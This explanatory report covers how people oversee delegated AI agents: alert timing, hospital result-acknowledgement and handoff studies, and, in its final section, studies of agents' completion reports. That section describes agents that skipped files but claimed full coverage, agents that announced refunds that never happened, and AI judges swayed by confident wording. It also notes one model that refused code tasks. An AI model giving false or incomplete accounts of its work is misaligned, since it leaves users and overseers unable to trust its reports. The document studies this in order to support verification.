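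Codex reports the end of a turn, which is the work it does between two messages from the user. A turn ends when the agent has written the list of orders, but also when it stops to ask whether to include phone orders. Alford, in *My setup for Claude Code + Codex Notifications in iTerm2 and VS Code*, found that the external command runs only at the end of a turn, not when Codex needs approval. Somebody who relies on that command for phone alerts would therefore not hear about an agent waiting for permission. The built-in alerts cover both finished turns and approval requests.

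According to Anthropic, Claude Code has separate internal events for finishing a response, for marking a task as completed, and for a turn that an error cut short. A user can tell these apart only if she sets up a script for each. In an October 2025 copy of the documentation, Anthropic describes the ordinary notification as going out when the agent needs permission or when the prompt has been idle for at least 60 seconds. In the second case the message is "Claude is waiting for your input", whether the agent is done or wants an answer.

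Settings on the user's own computer determine whether many of these alerts appear. Vaughan (2026) explains that Codex holds back its alerts while the user seems to be watching the terminal, and recommends that people who run it in a background pane set the condition to "always". On a Mac, the notification script that Anthropic suggests runs through Apple's Script Editor. If Script Editor lacks permission to show notifications, the script fails silently and macOS never prompts the user to grant it. The user would probably assume that the agent was still working.

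A team can't set up Codex alerts for everyone by putting a notification command in a project's shared settings. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* states that Codex ignores such commands there for security reasons, since anyone who downloaded the project would otherwise run them. Each person has to set up their own command, and an alert about a task goes to whoever set one up on the machine that ran the task.

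### When to interrupt

An alert that reaches the employee costs her some attention. In 2002 Daniel McFarlane, in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested four ways of timing it:

- **Immediate:** the computer breaks in at once.
- **Negotiated:** the computer shows that something is waiting, and the person decides when to deal with it.
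- **Mediated:** software estimates when the person can best be interrupted.
- **Scheduled:** interruptions come at fixed times.

Thirty-six people played a computer game that needed constant attention while a matching task kept interrupting them. No method of interrupting them was best on every measure. When interrupted immediately, people handled the matching task promptly but did worse at the game. McFarlane recommended negotiation except where small delays in handling the interruption are critical.

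*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz, 2007) examined interruptions in office work rather than in a laboratory game, using logs of 27 people's computer use over two weeks. When an email or instant-message alert drew people away from a task, they spent nearly ten minutes on average on the switch, then another 10 to 15 minutes getting back to focused work on the task. After 27% of suspensions, they took more than two hours to return.

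Batching means holding alerts and delivering them together. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Nicholas Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive their phone notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. People in the three-times-a-day group said they felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual. Those who received none reported little benefit and more anxiety about missing something. Because these results are self-reported, they are weaker evidence about work done than the logs are.

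None of the participants in these three studies was supervising agents, which limits how far the results carry over. An agent often sits idle until somebody answers its question, whereas most emails can wait without stopping anybody's work. McFarlane's exception for urgent interruptions may therefore cover agents' questions, while their completion notices seem more like email.

### What an hourly look costs

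If an employee checks her agents every hour on the hour, an event that happens at a random moment waits up to 60 minutes for her to see it, and 30 minutes on average. A task that pauses twice for questions and then finishes has three such waits, so it loses about 90 minutes. If she checks every *T* minutes, a task with *n* such events has an expected loss of *nT*/2 minutes.

If she gets immediate alerts only for questions, and answers them straight away, the two question waits nearly disappear. She still learns that the work is finished 30 minutes late on average. The total time lost falls from about 90 minutes to a little over 30, but she is interrupted twice.

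The average depends on events falling at random within the hour. After the first question, their timing isn't quite random, because the agent resumes when she looks. Suppose it starts at 9:00 and works for 25 minutes before each stop, and she takes two minutes to answer when alerted.

| Event | Hourly looks only | Immediate alerts for questions |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 9:25, answered 10:00 | 9:25, answered 9:27 |
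| Second question | 10:25, answered 11:00 | 9:52, answered 9:54 |
| Finished | 11:25, seen 12:00 | 10:19, seen 11:00 |
| Time spent waiting | 105 minutes | 45 minutes |

An immediate alert for the completion too would save another 41 minutes in this case. Whether that is worth a third interruption depends on whether anybody needs the list before 11:00. The agent isn't stuck, so waiting only means that she gets the result later. An error that stops the work should trigger an immediate alert, as questions do, because nothing more happens until she responds.

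Alerts for questions also take up her time. If each one took the 20 to 25 minutes that Iqbal and Horvitz's averages add up to, two questions would take 40 to 50 minutes of her own focused work to save the agent about an hour. The comparison is rough, since a yes-or-no answer may take less time than an email, but it suggests that she shouldn't accept the interruption for a list that nobody needs until tomorrow. McFarlane's negotiated method is a compromise in which a quiet badge shows that a question is waiting, and she answers at the next natural break. If that break comes after ten minutes on average, the task loses 10 + 10 + 30 = 50 minutes, and she chooses when to pause her own work.

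She can follow this policy only if her software separates questions from completions. Warp's alerts do, but with Codex's external command she would need a script to guess from the agent's last message which one it is, and the command would still miss approval requests. If the webhook for a question gets lost, the task waits until her hourly check, unless the assistant's ten-minute comparison with the stored state finds it first.

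## Acknowledging a result and taking it over: what hospitals have learned

At 11:00 the employee taps the phone alert about the rejected orders. The badge disappears, and her assistant marks the alert as read. A colleague who sees that mark might assume she is dealing with the orders, but she may have tapped the alert on her way into another meeting and forgotten it by lunch.

Doctors have the same problem when they order a scan, move on to other patients, and get the result hours or days later in a crowded electronic inbox. Researchers have traced what happened to thousands of such results, often by reading the patients' records, so hospitals are a good place to learn how reliably acknowledging a result means that someone will act on it.

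### Four meanings of "acknowledged"

People use the word for four different events, and each leaves something open.

| Meaning | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The message has reached an inbox or a device | Whether it belongs to the right person |
| Opened | Someone has displayed the message | Whether they understood it or plan to do anything |
| Responsibility accepted | A named person has agreed to deal with the result | Whether they will do it |
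| Acted upon | Someone has done what they thought the result called for | Whether they were right |

Software can automatically log when an alert is delivered and opened. But a person has to say that they accept responsibility, and the action they take may be a phone call that the alert system can't detect.

Wright, Lennox and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures*, reviewed the research on lost test results and interviewed five practitioners. The practitioners reported no consistent rule about who had to follow up a result (the doctor who ordered the test, the radiologist or the patient's regular doctor) or when that duty ended. For example, if an emergency doctor forwards a result to the patient's regular doctor, it isn't clear whether the emergency doctor is still responsible for following it up.

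### What happened to 1,196 alerts

When a radiologist at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Houston marks a scan as abnormal, the software puts an alert in the inbox of the clinician who ordered the scan. The alert disappears when somebody opens it, or after two weeks if nobody does.

In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues followed every such alert for outpatients there and at five satellite clinics from November 2007 to June 2008. Tracking software recorded whether any recipient had opened the alert within two weeks. A reviewer who didn't know whether it had been opened then searched the patient's record for a response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If the reviewer found none, the team phoned the clinician. An alert counted as lacking timely follow-up if nobody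 had acted on it within four weeks.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging studies performed | 123,638 | |
| Alerts sent | 1,196 | 0.97% of studies |
| Opened within two weeks | 979 | 81.9% of alerts |
| Not opened | 217 | 18.1% of alerts |
| Opened, but no timely follow-up | 71 | 7.3% of opened alerts |
| Not opened, and no timely follow-up | 21 | 9.7% of unopened alerts |

Clinicians had opened 71 of the 92 alerts that lacked timely follow-up. Of the 217 unopened alerts, 196 still got a timely response. Clinicians could read a scan report directly in the patient's record, for instance during a visit, without opening the alert. Trainee doctors left many alerts unopened, but the record showed a response to 74 of these, 34 by the trainee and 40 by another clinician.

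The difference between 7.3% and 9.7% could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from about two percentage points in favor of the unopened alerts to nearly seven in favor of the opened ones. Opening an alert may help somewhat, but an administrator who knew only which alerts people had opened would have had little idea which patients were getting care.

Of the 92 scans, 62 had raised a suspicion of a new cancer. Nine months after the scans, 26 had led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer. The researchers' phone calls probably prevented some harm, since clinicians took the appropriate action within a week in half of the cases.

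Those calls also showed that relying on the record alone would have overstated the number of lapses. The team found 131 alerts with no written response and judged that 20 needed none. It phoned about the other 111 and found that 92 were real lapses and 19 were not.

The study covers one hospital system and has no comparison group from before electronic records, but laboratory results at the VA followed a similar pattern. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011) reports that clinicians left 10.2% of abnormal laboratory alerts unread and about 7% without timely follow-up. Again, opening an alert was not significantly related to acting on it.

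### Two recipients did worse than one

When somebody other than the patient's regular clinician ordered a scan, the VA's software alerted both of them as a safeguard. Singh and colleagues found that nobody opened 24% of the alerts with two recipients, compared with 12% of those with one, even though an alert counted as opened if either recipient opened it.

If the two recipients opened alerts independently and equally often, each would have opened only about 51% of them, because the share neither opened was roughly 0.24, or 0.49 × 0.49. Sole recipients opened 88%. Some of the gap comes from trainees, who worked in the clinics for at most a day every two weeks. But after the researchers adjusted for the type of clinician, alerts with two recipients still had about twice the odds of going unopened by anyone and about twice the odds of lacking timely follow-up.

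The researchers suspected that each recipient assumed the other was handling the result. Seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that follow-up was somebody else's job. The team hadn't asked about this systematically, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

A conversation can settle who will act on a result. When a radiologist also phoned or spoke to a clinician, 3 of 206 alerts lacked timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 when the alert went out alone. These figures exclude patients admitted to hospital soon afterwards. The comparison overstates the benefit of talking, because radiologists mostly did so about emergencies, which tend to get quick attention anyway. They also couldn't report every abnormal scan by voice. One estimate from the interviews by Wright and colleagues was that this could mean calls for up to 80% of all tests.

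### An alert delivered to the wrong person

Software can also deliver an alert to somebody who can do nothing with it. At the Houston hospital, 40% of positive results from a screening test for colorectal cancer had no documented response after two weeks. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, interviewed 11 staff members and traced 490 alerts to find out why. The failure took several steps:

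1. Patients took a test card home, and many never returned it. The laboratory therefore entered an order only when a card came back.
2. Unless somebody had written the clinician's name on the card, the technician couldn't easily tell who had asked for the test. The laboratory entered one of its own staff as the person ordering it.
3. The staff expected the software to alert the patient's regular clinician as well, as its designers had intended.
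4. One setting was wrong, so for these orders the alert went only to the laboratory.

More than a third of the positive results never reached the regular clinician as an alert. Of these, 29.9% lacked timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of the others. After the hospital corrected the setting in November 2008, the rate in the affected group fell to 5.4% (3 of 55 alerts) and stayed low for four months. Follow-up of the other alerts didn't improve over the same period, so the drop probably wasn't due to clinicians becoming more diligent in general. The researchers never discovered when the error had begun.

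Each of these alerts had a recipient, so a log of deliveries would have looked normal. The researchers found the fault by starting with patients who had received no care and working backwards. A team that delegates to agents could work backwards from finished tasks that nobody used. Codex's alerts go to whoever configured the machine that ran the task, so they could fail in much the same way.

### Making everyone click

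A hospital can require clinicians to acknowledge every result. Li, Paoloni and colleagues studied an Australian emergency department that introduced this requirement in August 2013 (*Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*, 2020). Each report stayed on a list until a clinician opened it and pressed a button. For discharged patients, the researchers found evidence of acknowledgement for 70.6% of 1,654 reports from April 2013, before the change, and for 100% of 1,423 reports a year later.

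The two percentages measure slightly different things. Before the change, 95.6% of the evidence came from discharge summaries, in which a doctor had documented the result. Afterwards, the evidence was a button click, usually by a senior doctor clearing the list in a daily session. A sentence about a broken ankle in a discharge summary is probably better evidence that somebody used the result than a click is. Li and colleagues say it is unclear whether patients got better care.

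The list was still valuable because it showed the hospital which reports nobody had looked at. Before the change, 157 abnormal reports had gone unacknowledged. Independent emergency doctors judged 54 of them clinically significant, including one that showed a lump in a lung that might have been cancer. The new system also let a doctor forward a report with a reminder for the next shift, and the report then stayed on the list. The study cites others' recommendation that the doctor also pick an action from a menu, such as "contact patient" or "no further action". That would record a decision, which somebody could later compare with what happened.

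Compulsory clicks take time, though. Hysong and colleagues held six focus groups with 44 staff at two VA hospitals, and the most common complaint was the number of alerts. One clinician reported 60 to 70 a day at two or three minutes each, or two to three and a half hours in total. Another counted 150 in a day. Many alerts were only about intermediate steps, such as notes between departments about whether a patient had transport. One clinician objected to also receiving a surgeon's alerts, saying "I don't need to be a backup for him."

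Clinicians also wanted to track what they had started. Once they had processed an alert, they couldn't easily retrieve it, and nothing reminded them to check whether the follow-up test had taken place. Some deliberately left their notes unsigned so the software would keep alerting them. Staff in these groups reported what they believed, which doesn't prove that fewer alerts would mean fewer missed results. It does suggest that an employee with thirty agents will clear completion notices faster than she reads them, which is a separate problem from the interruptions themselves.

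Newer research gives little sign that hospitals have solved the problem. *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* (2024) found that clinicians at a South African hospital acknowledged only two-thirds of critical laboratory results within 24 hours. They responded no faster to automatic text messages than to phone calls, and some had never registered to receive the messages. In *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024) found fewer potentially missed follow-ups for most cancer-related tests after the VA reorganized primary care into teams, but the association was short-lived. A systematic review, *Communicating blood test results in primary care* (2025), still found that clinicians, other staff and patients disagreed about who was responsible for follow-up.

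### When the recipient is away

Results often arrive after the person who asked for them has gone home. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* (Challen, Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1.77 million abnormal blood results from an English hospital. Staff opened half of them within 90 minutes. After 30 days, 6.1% were still unopened on the system, though staff may have read some of those on paper. For results that came out late on a Friday, the unopened share was almost 10%. The share was also about four percentage points higher for results that the system had first filed under a temporary or duplicate patient record, where they were probably harder to find.

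*Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (2026) describes a child who reported pain on urinating the day before they were due to go home. The doctor on duty overnight ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child didn't know about it. The culture came back positive and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child returned with a severe infection that needed intensive care, but recovered fully. Doctors at the hospital took 8.4 days on average to mark a result in their inboxes as "done", and the average ranged from 0.4 to 44 days across departments.

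VA clinicians who are going away can name a surrogate to receive their alerts, but this works only if they remember to do it. Wahls and Cram (2007), in *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, asked 198 VA clinicians to rate eight possible improvements, and 106 replied. They rated a standard procedure for handing over results when a clinician is absent or leaves as the most helpful. It scored 1.58 on a scale where 1 meant "probably very helpful", barely ahead of an easier way to write result letters to patients, which scored 1.59. The survey collected opinions about these proposals but didn't test them.

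Escalation means passing an unanswered result to another named person after a fixed time. Unlike the VA's double alerts, it makes only one person at a time responsible for the result. Suppose an agent reports at 16:30 on a Friday that the shop has charged some customers twice. The employee has 30 minutes to accept the problem before it goes to her deputy, who has another 30 minutes before it goes to the manager. If each of them accepts 80% of such alerts, and their absences are unrelated, the chance that nobody accepts it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. On a Friday evening their absences tend to coincide, so the real figure would be higher, and the last person on the list should be someone on duty.

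The countdown has to stop only when somebody accepts responsibility. If opening the alert stopped it, the employee would cancel the escalation by tapping the alert on the way into her meeting, and her deputy would never hear about the double charges. The list of names also has to be current. *Push notifications for critical labs results* (2023) describes a hospital where laboratory staff delivered most critical results within about ten minutes. They often attributed the slower ones to calling the wrong clinician or not getting a call back.

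### Structured handoff

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (2024) describes a handoff as a transfer of patient information and accountability between two health professionals. At a change of shift, the outgoing doctor passes on a dozen or more patients in a short time and can easily leave something out. I-PASS is a checklist, named after the initials of its five items, that gives the conversation a fixed order. The right-hand column applies the checklist to the shop's list of rejected orders.

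| Element | At a change of shift | In a report on the rejected orders |
|---|---|---|
| **I**llness severity | How sick the patient is | How urgent the list is, given that customers are waiting |
| **P**atient summary | What brought the patient in, treatment so far, the plan | What the agent searched and how many orders it found |
| **A**ction list | What the next doctor has to do, or "nothing to do" | Write to the customers; look up 14 missing addresses |
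| **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | If a customer has since ordered by phone, don't write |
| **S**ynthesis by receiver | The next doctor restates the main points | The employee restates what the list covers and what she will do |

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and measured again for six months at the same time of year. Nurses searched records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

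Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the declines. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the drop. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one hospital the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, while at another it rose from 22.1 to 26.0, an increase that chance could explain. Handoffs improved at all nine, so better handoffs don't guarantee fewer errors. Medication errors, which made up about half of the total at the start, hardly changed.

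The program also included workshops, role-play, posters, and senior doctors who observed handoffs and gave feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the receiver's restatement from the rest. A later study of orthopedic surgery, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022), found that written handoffs were still better after 18 months but found no significant difference in outcomes such as readmissions. Keeping staff to the format takes continued effort, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the most evident limitation of the method.

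### What read-back catches

Aviation uses a stricter form of the receiver's restatement. An air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend to 10,000 feet, and the pilot repeats the altitude with the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens and corrects any mistake, so if the pilot misheard the altitude as 11,000 feet, both have a chance to find out within seconds.

The check depends on the controller listening closely. Controllers expect to hear the altitude they just gave, so they sometimes miss a wrong one. A pilot can also repeat the right altitude and then set the wrong one on the instruments. If the controller chose the wrong altitude in the first place, an accurate read-back won't reveal the mistake.

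Read-back can also fail when the two sides understand the same words differently. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew received instructions about the route to fly after takeoff. The co-pilot read the instructions back and added that the crew were now at takeoff. The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He replied "OK" and then told the crew to wait, but radio interference obscured everything after the "OK". The aircraft was already accelerating without permission to take off, and it struck another jet on the runway, killing 583 people.

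### What carries over to software agents

Naming one owner for each result is also easy to do with work delegated to an automated agent. The person who delegates a task can name its owner, usually herself, when she starts it, and mark any copies to colleagues as information only. The VA's double alerts suggest that sending a completion notice to a whole team channel is riskier than it looks. Escalation should work for delegated tasks too, although none of these hospital studies compared it with alerting more people.

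Restatement is useful at the start and end of a task. When the employee asks for the list, the agent is the receiver. If it replies that it will collect "all orders the form rejected last month", she can tell it before the work starts that she wants only those rejected over a postcode. Copilot, as described earlier, begins without any such exchange. When the list arrives, she becomes the receiver. If she writes that she will email all 212 customers because none of them has reordered, the agent could point out that 31 have done so by phone. Neither restatement guarantees that the receiver will then act correctly. Like the pilot who repeats the right altitude and sets another, an agent can restate the request correctly and then search the wrong month.

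Accountability does not pass between an employee and an agent as it does between doctors. An outgoing doctor hands over a responsibility she has held all night, and her colleagues can ask her the next morning why she left something out. An agent cannot hold responsibility in that sense, so the employee was answerable for the rejected orders the whole time the agent was working. If the agent's software reports that it has "accepted" a task, this means only that the program has taken it on. Similarly, if another program opens each completion notice and summarizes it for the employee, the log will show the notice as opened even though no person has seen it, so the log needs to record who or what opened it.

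I-PASS also assumes that the outgoing doctor knows the patient. Starmer and colleagues checked whether handoffs contained each element, but not whether the contents were true. An agent can fill in every heading and still be wrong. If it searched August instead of September, its report could still give a sensible urgency, a clear summary and a list of actions. The employee could restate all of it correctly and then write to the wrong customers. She would catch the mistake only by comparing a few of the orders with the shop's records.

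## Testing the agent's own report that the work is done

The agent that compiled the list of rejected orders also sends a completion report saying what it did: "I went through all 30 daily logs for September, found 212 rejected orders and checked every address." The employee can know exactly what the report says without knowing whether it is true.

A report like this can be false in two ways. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent did not do, according to its transcript, which records every command it ran and everything that came back. If the agent opened only 12 of the logs, "all 30" is an overclaim, even if the other 18 contained no rejected orders and the list is correct. A false success is a claim of completion that doesn't match the actual state of the system. For example, the agent may report that it has emailed the customers when the shop's mail server never sent anything.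 A false success is not always an overclaim, because the agent may have pressed "send" and received a mistaken confirmation.

### Five long reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaims with a set of tests called OverclaimBench. Agents had five long but feasible reading jobs, each ending in a short written assessment, and the files contained planted defects.

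| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review the security of a cloud setup | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next stretch of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

The defects included a billing service that stored full card numbers and a nightly backup that reported success although its remote copy had been failing for weeks. Before the experiment, the researchers confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported every defect, so an agent that read the right files had a fair chance of noticing them.

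Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. For the proprietary models, the researchers also made sure a task's files all fit within the amount of text the model could take in at once.

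Their test for reading was lenient. A file counted as "touched" if the agent's commands returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, so a search that printed one such line from a 300-line file was enough. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete run's final message and saved report with the list of files the agent had touched, and sorted the runs by what it had claimed to have done.

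| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and claimed full coverage | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |

In 622 of the 774 incomplete runs (80.4%), the agent's report misled the reader by making a false claim or not mentioning a gap. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

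Some of the false claims were extreme. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 touched a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Gaps that a report leaves out are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it didn't mention that it had never looked inside 85 of them. An agent can compile a file without seeing its contents. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 was candid about what it hadn't read. It reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

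The sorting relies on an AI judge, and AI judges do badly in some of the studies below. When the researchers had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, its verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or had just not mentioned that the work was incomplete. The judge could still be consistently wrong, but its task was easy. The researchers had already measured which files the agent touched, so the judge only had to work out what the agent claimed.

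The rates shouldn't be applied to every kind of delegated work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### How often a claim of full coverage is true

The employee has only the agent's claim that it read every file, so she needs to know how often such claims are true.

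The study doesn't count how many of the 366 complete runs claimed full coverage. If all of them did, 366 claims were true and 409 were false, which makes 47% the highest possible share of true claims. If only half of the complete runs made the claim, the share drops to 31%.

The 47% figure is generous because it counts a file as read if the agent saw one line of it. The agent saw every distinctive line of every file in only 19.3% of all runs, or about 220. If the agent claims to have read the files in full, at most 220 of those claims could be true and the same 409 would be false, so at most 35% would be true.

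The claim is still some evidence of full coverage. Before reading the report, the employee would have put the chance of full coverage at 32%, the share of runs that achieved it. The claim raises that chance to at most 47%.

These ceilings vary by model. The ceiling is 34% for Claude Sonnet 5, which had 25 complete runs and 48 false claims, and 69% for Grok-4.6, which had 18 complete runs and only 8 false claims. Grok's claims of full coverage were rarer and probably more reliable, but it left a gap unmentioned in 54 of its 100 runs, and its reports as a whole misled the reader more often than Opus 5's did.

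### What the false claims concealed

Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate of complete runs. Some of that difference may come from the mix of tasks, because the figures pool all five tasks and the defects in the proofs were generally harder to detect. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects of all, which the large number of proof reviews among them helps explain. Readers of their reports at least knew that someone still had to check the rest.

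Reading the evidence made a much larger difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen every relevant line, and 1.8% of the others.

Even with everything read, about one defect in six went unreported. To look into this, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form without mentioning the change. It also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. An agent asked to check the shop's postcode rule could similarly describe the rule it expects to find instead of the actual rule.

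### Reports built on other reports

An agent can give parts of its job to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and that report back to it. The employee then gets a summary of other agents' claims. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, telling the agents to use subagents in 600 runs and to work alone in another 600. They counted a file as touched if any of the agents touched it. The last row of the table gives the ceiling for these runs, calculated in the same way as the 47% ceiling.

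| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that skipped at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Highest possible share of true claims of full coverage | 55% | 81% |

Using subagents made the reviews better and claims of full coverage more reliable. The share of all runs that misled the reader fell from 46% to 30.5%, but only because fewer reviews were incomplete. When a review had a gap, the agent disclosed it only about 6% of the time, compared with 19% when it worked alone.

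A main agent that sees only its subagents' summaries may not know which files they skipped, so it could pass on a false claim without having the evidence against it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 system card for Opus 5 (a published account of the model's behavior and risks) that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". That would fit the result, though the experiment didn't test whether it was the cause. Agents can also check what they pass on, as Claude Fable 5 did in one review of the cloud setup. It had a subagent sweep part of the files, then verified its main findings and reported the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm.

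Developers also know that their models can falsely report success. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in coding work. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later and still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, so the training didn't solve the problem for long reviews.

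The researchers suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to have finished the work. An agent that reports a gap may score worse than one that reports the work as complete, especially if the grader sees only the report. They didn't test this explanation.

### Refunds that never happened

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which agents handle requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. After each conversation, a program compares the system's final state with the correct one.

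The agents completed 8,146 requests and failed 1,730. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616, the agent announced an action that had not taken place, such as a refund. In 753, it admitted that it couldn't finish or transferred the customer. The wording of the remaining 361 was ambiguous. Human labels matched this sorting for 91.5% of a sample of 200, which contained none of the ambiguous cases.

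Assuming the agents announced every real success, they told customers 8,762 times that the job was done, and 616 of those messages (7%) were false. The share would rise to 11% if all the ambiguous cases were also false announcements. It would also be higher if the agents finished some jobs without announcing it.

The rate depended heavily on the model. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that instead of checking the system, Qwen3-Max-Thinking argued in its reasoning that the action should have worked.

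Advani also analyzed older agents that ran on models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. These agents are useful mainly as history, but two of the four designs recorded "success" on every task they finished, 2,602 times in all, and never recorded "fail", so their status could only show that they had stopped.

### Why one figure is 53% and the other 7%

At least 53% of the claims in OverclaimBench were false, compared with roughly 7% in customer service. Most of the gap comes from differences in how often the agents did the work properly.

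Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent completes, and *c* the share of its failures that it reports as complete. If the agent reports every success, the share of its completion reports that are true is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*). In OverclaimBench, *s* was 32.1% and *c* was 52.8%, which gives 47%. In customer service, *s* was 82.5% and *c* was 35.6%, which gives 93%.

If the reviewing agents had succeeded as often as the customer-service agents, but had reported their failures no more honestly than they actually did, 90% of their claims would have been true (*s* = 82.5%, *c* = 52.8%). If they had instead been as honest as the customer-service agents but completed no more reviews, only 57% would have been true.

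So the employee can trust "done" more when the agent nearly always manages that kind of job, such as fixing a single form, than when it has to read 500 files. She needs some idea of its success rate on similar jobs, which she can get only by checking a number of them properly.

The two studies also tested different claims. An agent that falsely reports a refund leaves the customer with nothing, but one that overstates how much it checked may still deliver a useful result. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had skipped 46, yet it found three of the four defects.

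### When somebody else can look

In Advani's data, false successes accounted for 45% of failures in the airline conversations and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. Only the agent could change anything in the system in the airline and retail conversations, while in telecom a program playing the customer could check the state for itself.

If the agents announced every success, about 11% of "done" messages in the airline conversations were false and about 12% in retail, compared with 0.4% in telecom. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check them, but the telecom figure is based on 15 cases in a single domain, and the tasks there differed in other ways. Advani presents it as a pattern that needs testing.

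### Why AI judges believed the agents

The employee could ask a second AI model to read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried this with five models and five sets of instructions. In one set, Advani told the model to review the conversation turn by turn, and in another, Advani gave it a checklist.

He measured the results with AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect judge would score 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the transcript without the agent's final message, scored 0.640. Sonnet scored 0.632 when it was given the complete task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, so missing information about the task wasn't the main problem.

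The judges seem to have relied on the agents' tone. Advani examined three of the five judges for this. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the agent closed with confident language than when it admitted failure. "Your refund has been processed" counted in the agent's favor whether or not a refund had been made. All five judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

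A simple statistical program did much better than the judges. It counts words and pairs of words and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks it had not seen, it scored about 0.83. When Advani had each method flag the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and its score dropped to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It can help somebody decide which reports to check first, but it can't confirm that a particular refund exists.

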